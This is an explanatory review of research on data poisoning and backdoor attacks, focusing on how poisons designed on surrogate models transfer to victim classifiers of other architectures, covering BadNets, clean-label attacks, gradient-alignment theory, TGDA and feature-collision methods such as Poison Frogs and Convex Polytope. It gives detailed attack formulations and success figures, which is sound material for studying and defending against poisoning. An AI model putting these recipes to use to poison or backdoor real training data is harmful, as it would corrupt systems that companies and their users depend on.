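# Transfer of Clean-Label Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Between Model Architectures

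## How poisoned data, triggers and surrogate models work

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small share of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes a mistake of the attacker's choosing. Because the poison has to be in place before training starts, the attacker usually cannot see the model under attack. Many attackers therefore train or download a model of their own, called a surrogate, and design the poison on it, hoping that it will also work on the real model. Researchers call that success transfer. Transfer is hard when the surrogate's architecture (the design of the network) differs from the real model's. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) listed transfer between architectures as an open problem for backdoors whose poisoned examples all carry correct labels.

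Suppose a company wants software that sorts photographs into ten classes, including birds, dogs and trucks. It scrapes 50,000 labeled pictures from the web, 5,000 per class, and trains an image classifier on them. The company is the victim, and its classifier is the victim model. Goldblum and colleagues point out that an attacker only has to leave altered pictures online and wait for the company to scrape them. The attacker never accesses the company's computers.

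The classifier is a neural network, which turns pixel values into a probability for each class through successive layers of simple calculations. The architecture determines the calculations and their order, and the weights, usually millions of numbers, determine their results. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the gap between the network's outputs and the labels. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each step. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, write a trained model as $f_\theta$, where $f$ is the architecture and $\theta$ the weights. This notation is useful here because training the same $f$ from two different random starts produces two different $\theta$.

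The attacker's knowledge varies between experiments. In the backdoor study *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker can read the whole clean training set but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, weights, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), random start or training procedure.

### What the attacker wants and how much they may change

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the victim model to misclassify one chosen, unmodified test picture, such as labeling a photograph of one particular dog "bird". In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a small checkered square in the corner of a picture. The model then labels any dog with the square "bird". It labels pictures without the square normally, so the company's own accuracy tests show nothing wrong.

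Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big],$$

where $T$ adds the trigger to a test picture $x$ with true label $y$. The condition on the right leaves out pictures that already belong to the target class, since the classifier would get those "right" without any backdoor. A targeted attack on a single picture either works or fails, so there the rate comes from repeating the whole attack with many different target pictures.

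Two limits keep the attack hard to notice. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. If the attacker alters 500 of the company's pictures, all of them birds, that is 1% of the whole set and 10% of the bird class. Papers use both conventions, so readers need to know which one a percentage refers to. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 16.

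### Wrong labels: a trigger that needs no model

The simplest backdoors are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied training images, added a fixed mark to the copies and gave them labels of their choice. For handwritten digits, the mark was a small pattern or a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the network gave the false label to more than 99% of marked test digits. For road signs, the mark was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs.

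The attacker in those experiments also ran the training, and had to adjust the step size for some digit attacks before training settled. Chen and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who could only add examples to the training set of a face-recognition system and knew neither the system's architecture nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%.

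This method does not need a surrogate model. A picture of a dog with the label "bird" contains nothing bird-like, and the patch is the only thing that all such pictures share and that goes with their label. Whatever the architecture, training can lower the loss on all of them at once by linking the patch to "bird", so Goldblum and colleagues class such attacks as model-agnostic.

Experiments on how well this holds up often use the same few architectures. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture. ResNet also has residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. MobileNet is a small convolutional network for phones that saves computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and relates every patch to every other using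 a mechanism called attention.

The fixed patch generally works across architectures. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) mainly uses a ResNet-18 (18 is the number of layers), but it also tests a VGG-16, on which the BadNets patch reached 100% on both a set of objects and a set of celebrity faces. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, covers a ResNet, a VGG and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. BadNets worked on all three, and best on the VGG.

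An attack designed without a surrogate model can still work better on some architectures than on others. In *BadRes* (2022), the BadNets patch's success rate on vision transformers fell to about 85% for larger images, perhaps because a small patch touches only a few of the squares into which the network divides the image. *BackdoorBench* found that VGG was generally the hardest of the three networks to backdoor with subtler triggers that vary from image to image, such as a slight warping. It tentatively suggests that residual connections, which VGG lacks, amplify the trigger's signal as it passes through the network. All of these attacks used mislabeled images.

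### Correct labels: the true features compete with the trigger

Wrong labels are easy to spot, because a person who looks through the company's bird folder will notice the dogs. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the label a human would give it, so the attacker can add the patch only to images of birds.

The attack is much less effective when the poisoned images must be correctly labelled. Turner and colleagues added the BadNets patch to up to 25% of the correctly labelled images (presumably those in the target class, since each of the ten classes makes up only a tenth of the data). The attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten target classes. A model can already predict the label "bird" from the beak, feathers and wings, so learning the patch doesn't improve its predictions.

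The arithmetic of training makes the point more exactly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, and the last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Say the network has learned to recognise birds and gives a patched bird a probability of 0.99 for "bird". The gradient on that score is then −0.01, and training has almost nothing left to correct. A patched dog with the label "bird" might get a probability of 0.01, which makes the gradient −0.99, about a hundred times stronger. That pull continues until the network picks up the patch.

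Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, call this competition an antagonistic effect. They took two attacks that normally use wrong labels and restricted them to correct ones. Even with 80% of the target class poisoned (0.8% of the whole 100-class dataset), the attack success rate was at most 2.16% on a VGG-16 and 0.96% on a ResNet-18. Part of the failure is due to both attacks using a different trigger for every picture, since Zhu and colleagues show separately that such triggers are harder to learn than a fixed one.

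To measure how hard the true features are to suppress, they also added noise designed to damage those features, up to ε = 16/255, to every training picture and trained on the result. Accuracy on normal test pictures fell from 86% to 77% for the VGG and from 80% to 65% for the ResNet. Both networks still learned the classes fairly well, so the true features are hard for an attacker to drown out.

One remedy is to make the poisoned birds harder to recognise as birds, so that the patch becomes useful again. Turner and colleagues do this by changing each picture, before adding the trigger, to

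$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta).$$

The formula selects, from all pictures within ε of the original, the one on which a classifier with weights $\theta$ does worst. The victim's weights do not exist yet, so $\theta$ has to come from a surrogate, another classifier trained beforehand. This makes the attack depend on architecture. The BadNets patch is visible to a person and, in effect, to any network. A perturbation computed from $\theta$ makes a bird hard to recognise for the network with those weights, but whether it does the same for a different network is uncertain in each case.

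Clean-label attacks that use other methods often need a surrogate too. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that they typically require more elaborate optimisation, stronger assumptions about access to the model, or surrogate data. One exception is *Checkerboard* (2026), whose trigger comes from a formula and needs neither a surrogate nor any data.

### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

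Behind the different recipes lies one mathematical problem. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, write the main kinds of poisoning as versions of it. For a targeted attack with clean labels it looks like this:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x_t;\theta^*(\delta)),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

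The right-hand part describes the victim's training, in which the victim looks for weights that minimise the loss on $n$ pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Some of these pictures carry a perturbation $\delta_i$. The left-hand part describes the attacker's goal, which is to choose the perturbations so that the trained model classifies the target picture $x_t$ as $y_{\text{adv}}$. The poison budget limits how many $\delta_i$ can be nonzero, and ε limits their size. For a backdoor, the attacker's loss is an average over many pictures with the trigger, rather than the loss on $x_t$ alone. A further term can keep accuracy on clean pictures high.

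For some classical models, the attacker can use an exact solution to the inner problem, but deep networks have no such solution in practice. Gu and colleagues note that finding the best weights is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every case in reasonable time), so training relies on a heuristic that stops at a point with low loss. That point depends on the random start and the order of the training images, so the attacker has no single $\theta^*$ to aim at.

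The second obstacle is cost. To improve the perturbations by following a gradient, the attacker must know how the trained weights would move if a pixel changed. If training does reach a well-behaved minimum, calculus gives the answer:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}.$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the victim's training loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives for every pair of weights. As Cinà and colleagues explain, the memory needed for the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, and the computing time grows with the cube. ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have some 120 trillion entries and fill nearly 500 terabytes. The attacker would need a new Hessian after each change to the poison. Practical attacks therefore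 use approximations, such as simulating a few steps of training and differentiating through them.

A third difficulty is that an attacker who does not know the victim model knows neither $F$ nor the training procedure that produces $\theta^*$, and more computation cannot solve this. The attacker instead trains a surrogate to stand in for both, designs the attack with full access to it, and then uses the result against the real target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this procedure for attacks on finished models, and poisoning follows the same pattern.

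### What can differ between surrogate and victim

Even a careful attacker gets some things wrong about the victim. The differences fall under four headings:

- Initial weights. The victim starts from its own random values, so its final weights differ from the surrogate's even if everything else matches.
- Training procedure. This covers the optimiser, the step size, the number of passes through the data and data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of pictures during training, which can cut off a trigger in the corner.
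- Data. The attacker may have only part of the victim's training set, or similar pictures from elsewhere.
- Architecture. The surrogate might be a ResNet and the victim a VGG.

Changing the architecture also means changing the initial weights, because one network's weights do not fit into another. An experiment that compares the surrogate directly with a victim of another architecture therefore measures the combined effect of both changes. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time on the surrogate's own weights, 60% on a newly trained network of the same design and 30% on a different design. Retraining then lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 30. The 60% figure comes from a same-architecture test, often called "grey-box". The 30% figure comes from an unknown-architecture test, or "black-box", provided that the victim's design was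 not among the surrogates.

Papers use the colour names inconsistently, though. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor triggers, uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model, and Cinà and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who know part of it.

Transfer depends heavily on whether the victim trains from scratch or fine-tunes. Training from scratch learns all the weights starting from random values, while fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody has already trained, often a public one. In the simplest version of fine-tuning, the victim keeps that model's feature extractor, the layers that turn a picture into a list of numerical features, and trains only a new final classifier on top. If the attacker uses the same public model as the surrogate, the surrogate and victim have identical feature extractors, so the attack does not have to transfer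 between architectures.

Fine-tuning only the last layer can still prevent a backdoor from working. *SoK* tested dirty-label patches on four pre-trained networks, with 0.5% to 2% of the whole training set poisoned. On AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, the attack's success rate was close to 0% when the victim retrained only the last layer. The backdoor began to work once the victim retrained the whole block of final layers. Much of the failure therefore came from the frozen layers, though someone reading a table of results by architecture might attribute it to AlexNet's design.

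Theory suggests the same for dirty labels. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a deliberately small model exactly, with a single artificial neuron and data from two bell-shaped clouds of points. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned fraction of one class and $\alpha$ the trigger strength that the attack needs. With frozen features, $\alpha$ grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the features adapt to the data, $\alpha$ grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong. In their tests with neural networks on three standard image sets, the networks that learned their features also needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

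Some attackers design their poison perturbations around the features that one particular extractor produces. If the victim updates that extractor during training, those features shift, and Cinà and colleagues report that these attacks then fail completely.

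## The first explanation of why poisoning transfers, 2008 to 2019

The first surrogates in poisoning research were substitute data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, which then treats the ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail.

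Ideally the attacker would include every word in the victim's future mail, but the attacker has not seen that mail. Nelson and colleagues tried two substitutes, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. The two lists shared about 61,000 words. The Usenet list caused the filter to block considerably more legitimate mail because it also included slang and misspellings that people use in real messages. With either list, about 100 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter not worth using. The attacker knew the learning algorithm, so the damage depended on how closely the substitute words matched the victim's mail.

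Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, brought gradients into the design of the poison. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by the widest margin it can find, and its solution shifts smoothly when a training point moves. An attacker can therefore compute which small change to a poisoned picture would most increase the trained model's errors, make that change, retrain and repeat. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, adding one mislabeled picture to 100 training pictures raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the victim's training data, but called this generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use a surrogate training set from the same source.

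### Substituting the learner

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) distinguished attackers who know the learning algorithm but not the training set (surrogate data) from attackers who know the training set but not the algorithm (surrogate learner). They tested the surrogate-learner case, which they said nobody had done before for poisoning.

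Their attack avoids the Hessian described earlier. It trains the surrogate for a limited number of steps, then works backwards through them, adding up how a change to the poison would have altered each one. They used three learners: logistic regression, Adaline (another linear classifier, trained on squared error) and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The tasks were spam detection and ransomware detection, with 100 training examples and up to 20 mislabeled poisons.

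When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim and poison made up 15% of the training data, the attack raised the spam error of the linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the neural network's to as much as 25%. Poisons made on one linear classifier did almost the same damage to the other. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the neural network. Poisons made on the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

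The linear results isolate the effect of the learner unusually well. The surrogate and victim had the same training data, and random initialization matters little because both linear classifiers have convex training losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Initialization matters for the neural network, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the architecture.

### The loss that a borrowed perturbation causes

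Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, published at a security conference in 2019, offered a general explanation. They began with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters a test picture to fool a finished model. Let $\ell(x)$ be the victim's loss on picture $x$, and let $g = \nabla_x \ell(x)$ be its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

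$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top g.$$

The attacker cannot compute $g$, but can compute the surrogate's gradient $\hat g$ at the same picture. If the perturbation may have a total length of at most $r$, the best choice on the surrogate is to go the full distance along its gradient, $\hat\delta = r\,\hat g / \lVert \hat g \rVert$. Putting this into the first formula gives the rise in the victim's loss:

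$$\Delta \ell \approx r\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = r\,\lVert g\rVert \times \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The factor $r\lVert g\rVert$ is the gain from a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the victim. The fraction after it is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, called the gradient alignment. So the transferred gain equals the white-box gain times the alignment.

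Suppose the step has length 1, the victim's gradient has length 2 and the alignment is 0.25. An attacker with full knowledge of the victim raises its loss by 1 × 2 = 2, and the surrogate's perturbation raises it by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. To first order, the perturbation leaves the victim's loss unchanged at an alignment of 0 and lowers it at a negative alignment. The length of the surrogate's gradient does not affect these results, so a large increase in the surrogate's loss does not indicate how much the victim's loss will rise.

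Most image attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's total length. The best perturbation then moves every pixel by the full limit, ε, in the direction of the surrogate's gradient sign. The gain on the victim depends on the share of its gradient, summed in absolute value, that lies in pixels where the two gradients have the same sign. If that share is 62.5%, the remaining 37.5% counts against the attacker, and the transferred gain is 62.5 − 37.5 = 25% of the white-box gain.

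### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues draw three measurable quantities from this analysis. One is the size of the victim's input gradients, $\lVert g\rVert$, which determines the maximum damage and which the attacker cannot influence. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, tends to make these gradients smaller. Gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same type, so a linear SVM with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to attack.

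Alignment determines how close to that ceiling an attack using a given surrogate can get. An attacker who cannot see the victim model cannot measure alignment, so in practice it helps explain results after the fact but offers only rough guidance beforehand.

The last quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss. It is the variance of the loss at an attack point when the surrogate is trained again and again on fresh samples from the same source:

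$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2.$$

Variability does not appear in the first-order formula, but it matters because real attacks take many steps. On a bumpy loss surface, the attacker may climb a peak specific to one surrogate, which even a model of the same type trained on other data may lack. Averaging the gradients of an ensemble helps evasion attacks transfer, and Demontis and colleagues argue that a single strongly regularised surrogate has a similar effect with less computation.

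### From test pictures to training pictures

A poisoned picture affects the victim only through training, so the gradient needs a new definition. The loss is now the victim's loss on clean validation pictures after it has trained on the poison. For a poisoned picture $x$, the chain rule combines the gradient of that loss with the earlier formula for how poison moves the trained weights:

$$g_{\text{poison}} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*).$$

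The last factor is the weight change that would hurt validation performance most, and the other two convert it into pixel changes in the poisoned picture.

All three factors depend on the architecture. The result nevertheless has exactly one number per pixel, whatever the number of weights, so the cosine between surrogate and victim exists even for very different designs. The rest of the derivation carries over unchanged. (The gradient-matching attacks of 2020 and later align gradients with respect to the weights, which is a different comparison.)

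### The digit and face experiments

The main poisoning experiment used images of handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 clean images for training, 1,000 for designing the attack and 1,000 for testing. Demontis and colleagues added up to 125 poisoned images, or 20% of the resulting training set, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

The team made the poisons on four types of surrogate: linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers (linear models fitted by penalised least squares). Each type had a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The victims were the same eight models plus two random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), two fully connected neural networks and one convolutional network. The team used no neural surrogates because they considered efficient poisoning of neural networks for general damage an open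 problem.

Weakly regularised models, which have larger gradients, were more vulnerable to white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the victim, than strongly regularised models of the same type. Attacks also transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. Part of this evidence is nearly automatic, because perturbations that follow similar gradients will look alike. Stronger evidence is that the ratio of the victim's error under the transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack also rose with alignment.

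For evasion, strongly regularised surrogates with low variability transferred best on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. For poisoning, the best surrogates were generally those whose regularisation matched the victim's, because their gradients aligned better. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception, and did better against linear victims. Low variability mattered less for poisoning, and SVM surrogates with higher variability even transferred better. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the poisoning loss is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so surrogates differ mainly in gradient alignment.

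The face experiment asked classifiers to tell the most-photographed of six celebrities from the other five, with 300 training pictures and again ten repetitions. It confirmed the main pattern, but average transfer did not differ significantly between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75), which the team attributes to the small training sets.

Some transferred poisons did more damage than white-box poisons. The first-order formula cannot account for this, since a cosine cannot exceed 1, but it describes only one small step and the attack takes many. Over those steps, a white-box attacker can get stuck at a low local maximum of the victim's loss, while an attacker using a smoother surrogate can move past it to a higher one. Alignment at the starting point therefore helps predict the outcome of a long attack but cannot fully determine it.

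Random forests resisted the transferred poisons well, and so did neural networks when the poisons came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues think such models have enough capacity to memorise odd training images without changing their predictions on other images.

### Attacks that tolerate a changed learner

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, kept the poison fixed and changed the victim's training. Their victims were linear spam classifiers that first discarded suspicious training examples. The poison amounted to 3% of the clean training set. They compared three ways of making it:

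- The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss through training, much as Biggio and colleagues had done.
- The KKT attack first picks a set of bad weights, then solves for poisons that make those weights the best fit to the training data.
- The min-max attack keeps adding the permitted example that the current model fits worst, provided that a model with the chosen bad weights would fit it well.

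When the attacker knew the learner exactly, these attacks raised the error from 3% to 18.3%, 22.5% and 23.7% respectively. Koh and colleagues then cut the victim's regularisation to a tenth of what the attacker had assumed. Against a defence that removes examples far from the average of their class, the min-max attack still produced 22% error, while the error from the influence attack fell below 10%. All three attacks still worked when the victim used a different loss function or made only a single pass through the data, unless the victim discarded the training examples with the highest loss.

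The influence attack was thus the least robust overall, plausibly because it tunes its poisons to small changes in one exact solution, whereas the other two attacks push towards a distant set of bad weights that many similar learners would also reach. Koh and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment, so their results cannot confirm this. Every victim was also a linear classifier, so the experiment tested changes in training procedure but not in architecture.

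The two studies reached opposite results on regularisation. Demontis and colleagues found strongly regularised victims harder to poison. Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation generally made the damage worse when the defence did not depend on the trained model, because a constrained model cannot fit the poison and the clean data at the same time. These results can both hold because the set-ups differ. Demontis and colleagues designed a new white-box attack for each victim, while Koh and colleagues reused poisons made for one setting. Still, the size of the victim's gradients evidently does not reliably predict the damage from a fixed set of poisons.

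### Neural networks as surrogates

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) ran a test with neural networks on both sides, which the earlier work lacked. Their attack, TGDA, uses a separate network to turn clean pictures into poisons in large batches, keeping their original labels. After each update to this network, the surrogate takes 20 training steps on the poisoned data. The updates approximate the inverse-Hessian formula above without building the Hessian.

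They tested transfer on the full ten-class set of handwritten digits, adding poisons equal to 3% of the training set and training each victim from scratch. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Victim: logistic regression | Victim: fully connected network | Victim: convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
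| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The diagonal shows the tests where the poisons were made on the same architecture as the victim. Poisons made on the convolutional network affected all three victims, and they hurt logistic regression more than poisons made on logistic regression itself did. Poisons made on the two simpler models lost most of their effect on other architectures, except that those from the fully connected network kept a little over half of their effect against the convolutional network.

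Alignment alone does not easily explain these numbers. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so the formula predicts that each model's poisons will achieve the same share of the other's white-box gain. The diagonal is the best available measure of that gain. By that measure, poisons made on logistic regression achieved 24% of the gain on the convolutional network, while poisons made on the convolutional network achieved 115% of the gain on logistic regression. Accuracy is only a rough proxy for loss, and the two attacks produce different images, where the gradients may align differently. Even so, the surrogate evidently affects which poisons the attack finds as well as how well they transfer.

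The result also qualifies two earlier findings. Simple surrogates had worked best for evasion, but here the most complex surrogate transferred best. Muñoz-González and colleagues had found that poisons from a neural network barely affected linear models, but Lu and colleagues saw this only for the fully connected network, so nonlinearity alone does not make a network a poor surrogate.

The damage was small throughout, and the 2017 back-gradient attack did even less on the full dataset. When the attacker knew the victim's design, it lowered accuracy by 0.37 points for the fully connected network and 0.09 points for the convolutional network, after 239 and 2,153 hours of computing, respectively. Lu and colleagues also found that the older attacks weaken as the training set grows, even when the share of poison stays the same. Experiments with 100 or 500 training examples therefore probably overstate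 the damage such poisons would do to a realistic victim.

### How far the explanation reaches

For poisoning, the evidence behind the alignment account is narrower than the claim in Cinà and colleagues' 2022 survey that attacks designed on a surrogate transfer with high probability under mild conditions. Demontis and colleagues compared transferred with white-box poisons only on models with convex training losses, the only ones they could attack with full knowledge. Their poisoning experiments used neural networks as victims but never as surrogates. Koh and colleagues warn that a poison that works on a neural network trained from one random start may fail on the same network trained from another. If so, low alignment might come from retraining alone, even with the same architecture.

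All of these transfer experiments measured a general loss of accuracy. A targeted attack needs to change the model's answer for only one picture, which Demontis and colleagues call a much more modest aim. Suciu, Marginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, had already studied targeted attacks under limited knowledge, on four tasks with three kinds of classifier. The derivation still applies if the loss on the target picture replaces the validation loss. But the finding that variability hardly matters may not carry over, because it concerned a loss averaged over many validation pictures, and the loss on a single picture can vary much more between training runs.

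A deeper limit lies in the formula for the poisoning gradient, which assumes a model that has settled at a minimum. A neural network trained from scratch passes through many sets of weights, and the poison acts on it at every step. If training takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the back-gradient calculation amounts to

$$g_{\text{poison}} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t^\top\,(I-\eta H_{t+1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{T-1})\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T).$$

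Here $M_t$ describes how a change to the poisoned picture alters the update at step $t$, and the product of brackets, which is empty for the last step, carries that alteration through all later steps. Two networks can align closely at their final weights and still differ in the earlier terms, so alignment measured at one moment is not enough to determine whether the poison will transfer. The surrogate would have to resemble the victim throughout training.

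Koh and colleagues point out that targeted attacks can avoid some of this difficulty. The attacker adds training examples that resemble the target picture but have a different label, which requires much less knowledge of the parameters the model will have after training.

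## Targeted poisons built in feature space, 2018 to 2020

An attacker needs little knowledge of the victim's trained weights to add mislabelled pictures that resemble the target, but anyone who checks the labels will notice that they are wrong. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses poisons whose labels look correct. Each poison looks to a person like the class on its label, but in a particular neural network it has almost the same features as the target, which belongs to another class. This match is called a feature collision.

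### Collisions in a known network

Suppose the attacker wants the victim to label one bird photograph, the target $t$, as "dog". The attacker starts from an ordinary dog photograph $b$, called the base, and computes the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the extractor produces for picture $x$. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog photograph, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The computation alternates between a gradient step that shrinks the feature distance and a correction that moves every pixel part of the way back to the base.

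The victim then trains a linear classifier on the frozen features. With two classes, the classifier computes a score $w^\top\phi(x)+c$ and answers "dog" if it is positive. The scores of the poison and the target can differ only by a limited amount:

$$\big|\,w^\top\phi(p)-w^\top\phi(t)\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\phi(p)-\phi(t)\rVert.$$

Training raises the poison's score because the poison is labeled "dog". Once that score exceeds the right-hand side, the target's score is positive too. The target is not in the training set, so training never corrects its label directly.

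Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The victim froze the feature extractor and trained a new final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. A single poison succeeded in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target, whereas an earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The poison rotated the classifier's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was the same with a perturbation bound of 2/255.

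The task suited the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attacker also had the victim's exact feature extractor, so the poison did not have to transfer to a different one.

### Why a collision rarely survives a change of network

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, studied the case where the attacker does not know the extractor. They observed that different extractors produce different feature spaces, so images that are close together in one may not be close in another.

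A linear approximation shows why. If the attacker changes the base picture by a small $\delta$, its features move by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. A collision requires

$$J\delta = \phi(t)-\phi(b),$$

which is one equation per feature. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values to adjust, and a ResNet-18 usually has 512 features, so many different perturbations would produce a collision. Another network has its own $J$ and its own features for both pictures. A perturbation that solves the first network's equations has no particular reason to solve the second's. This applies equally to a network of the same architecture with new weights, since $J$ depends on the weights.

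The natural remedy is to ask for a collision in several surrogates at once. Zhu and colleagues wrote this as a sum over $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons:

$$L_{\text{FC}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\lVert\phi^{(i)}(x_j)-\phi^{(i)}(t)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi^{(i)}(t)\rVert^2}.$$

The division stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. There was some reason to hope that the poisons would transfer, because research on evasion attacks had found perturbations that fool several models trained on the same data.

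But each extra surrogate adds equations. Three of the networks used, SENet18, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, commonly have 512, 2,048 and 1,024 features for pictures of this size. Together they impose 3,584 equations on a picture with 3,072 adjustable values, so an exact collision in all three is generally impossible even without a limit on the perturbation. To get close, the optimiser often adds visible traces of the target to the poison. In one example, where the poisons were pictures of hooks and the target was a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one of the hooks, which a person checking the labels could spot.

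### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues therefore asked for less. Their attack, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target in feature space instead of placing each one on top of it. It relies on the convex hull of the poisons, the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between its own points. For two poisons the hull is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the poisons with no negative weights:

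$$\phi(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi(x_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1.$$

Their central proposition is that this condition holds exactly when every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label.

One direction of the proof holds because a linear classifier's decision regions are convex. The classifier labels a point "dog" when the score for "dog" is higher than the score for every other class. Each comparison limits the "dog" region to one side of a flat boundary, and the intersection of such half-spaces is convex. If the region contains all the poisons, it therefore contains their convex hull, which includes the target.

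For the other direction, suppose the target lies outside the hull. Let $u$ be the point of the hull closest to $\phi(t)$, and draw a flat boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. All the poisons lie on $u$'s side, since otherwise the hull would contain a point closer to $\phi(t)$ than $u$. A linear classifier with this boundary can label all the poisons "dog" and the target something else, so the guarantee fails.

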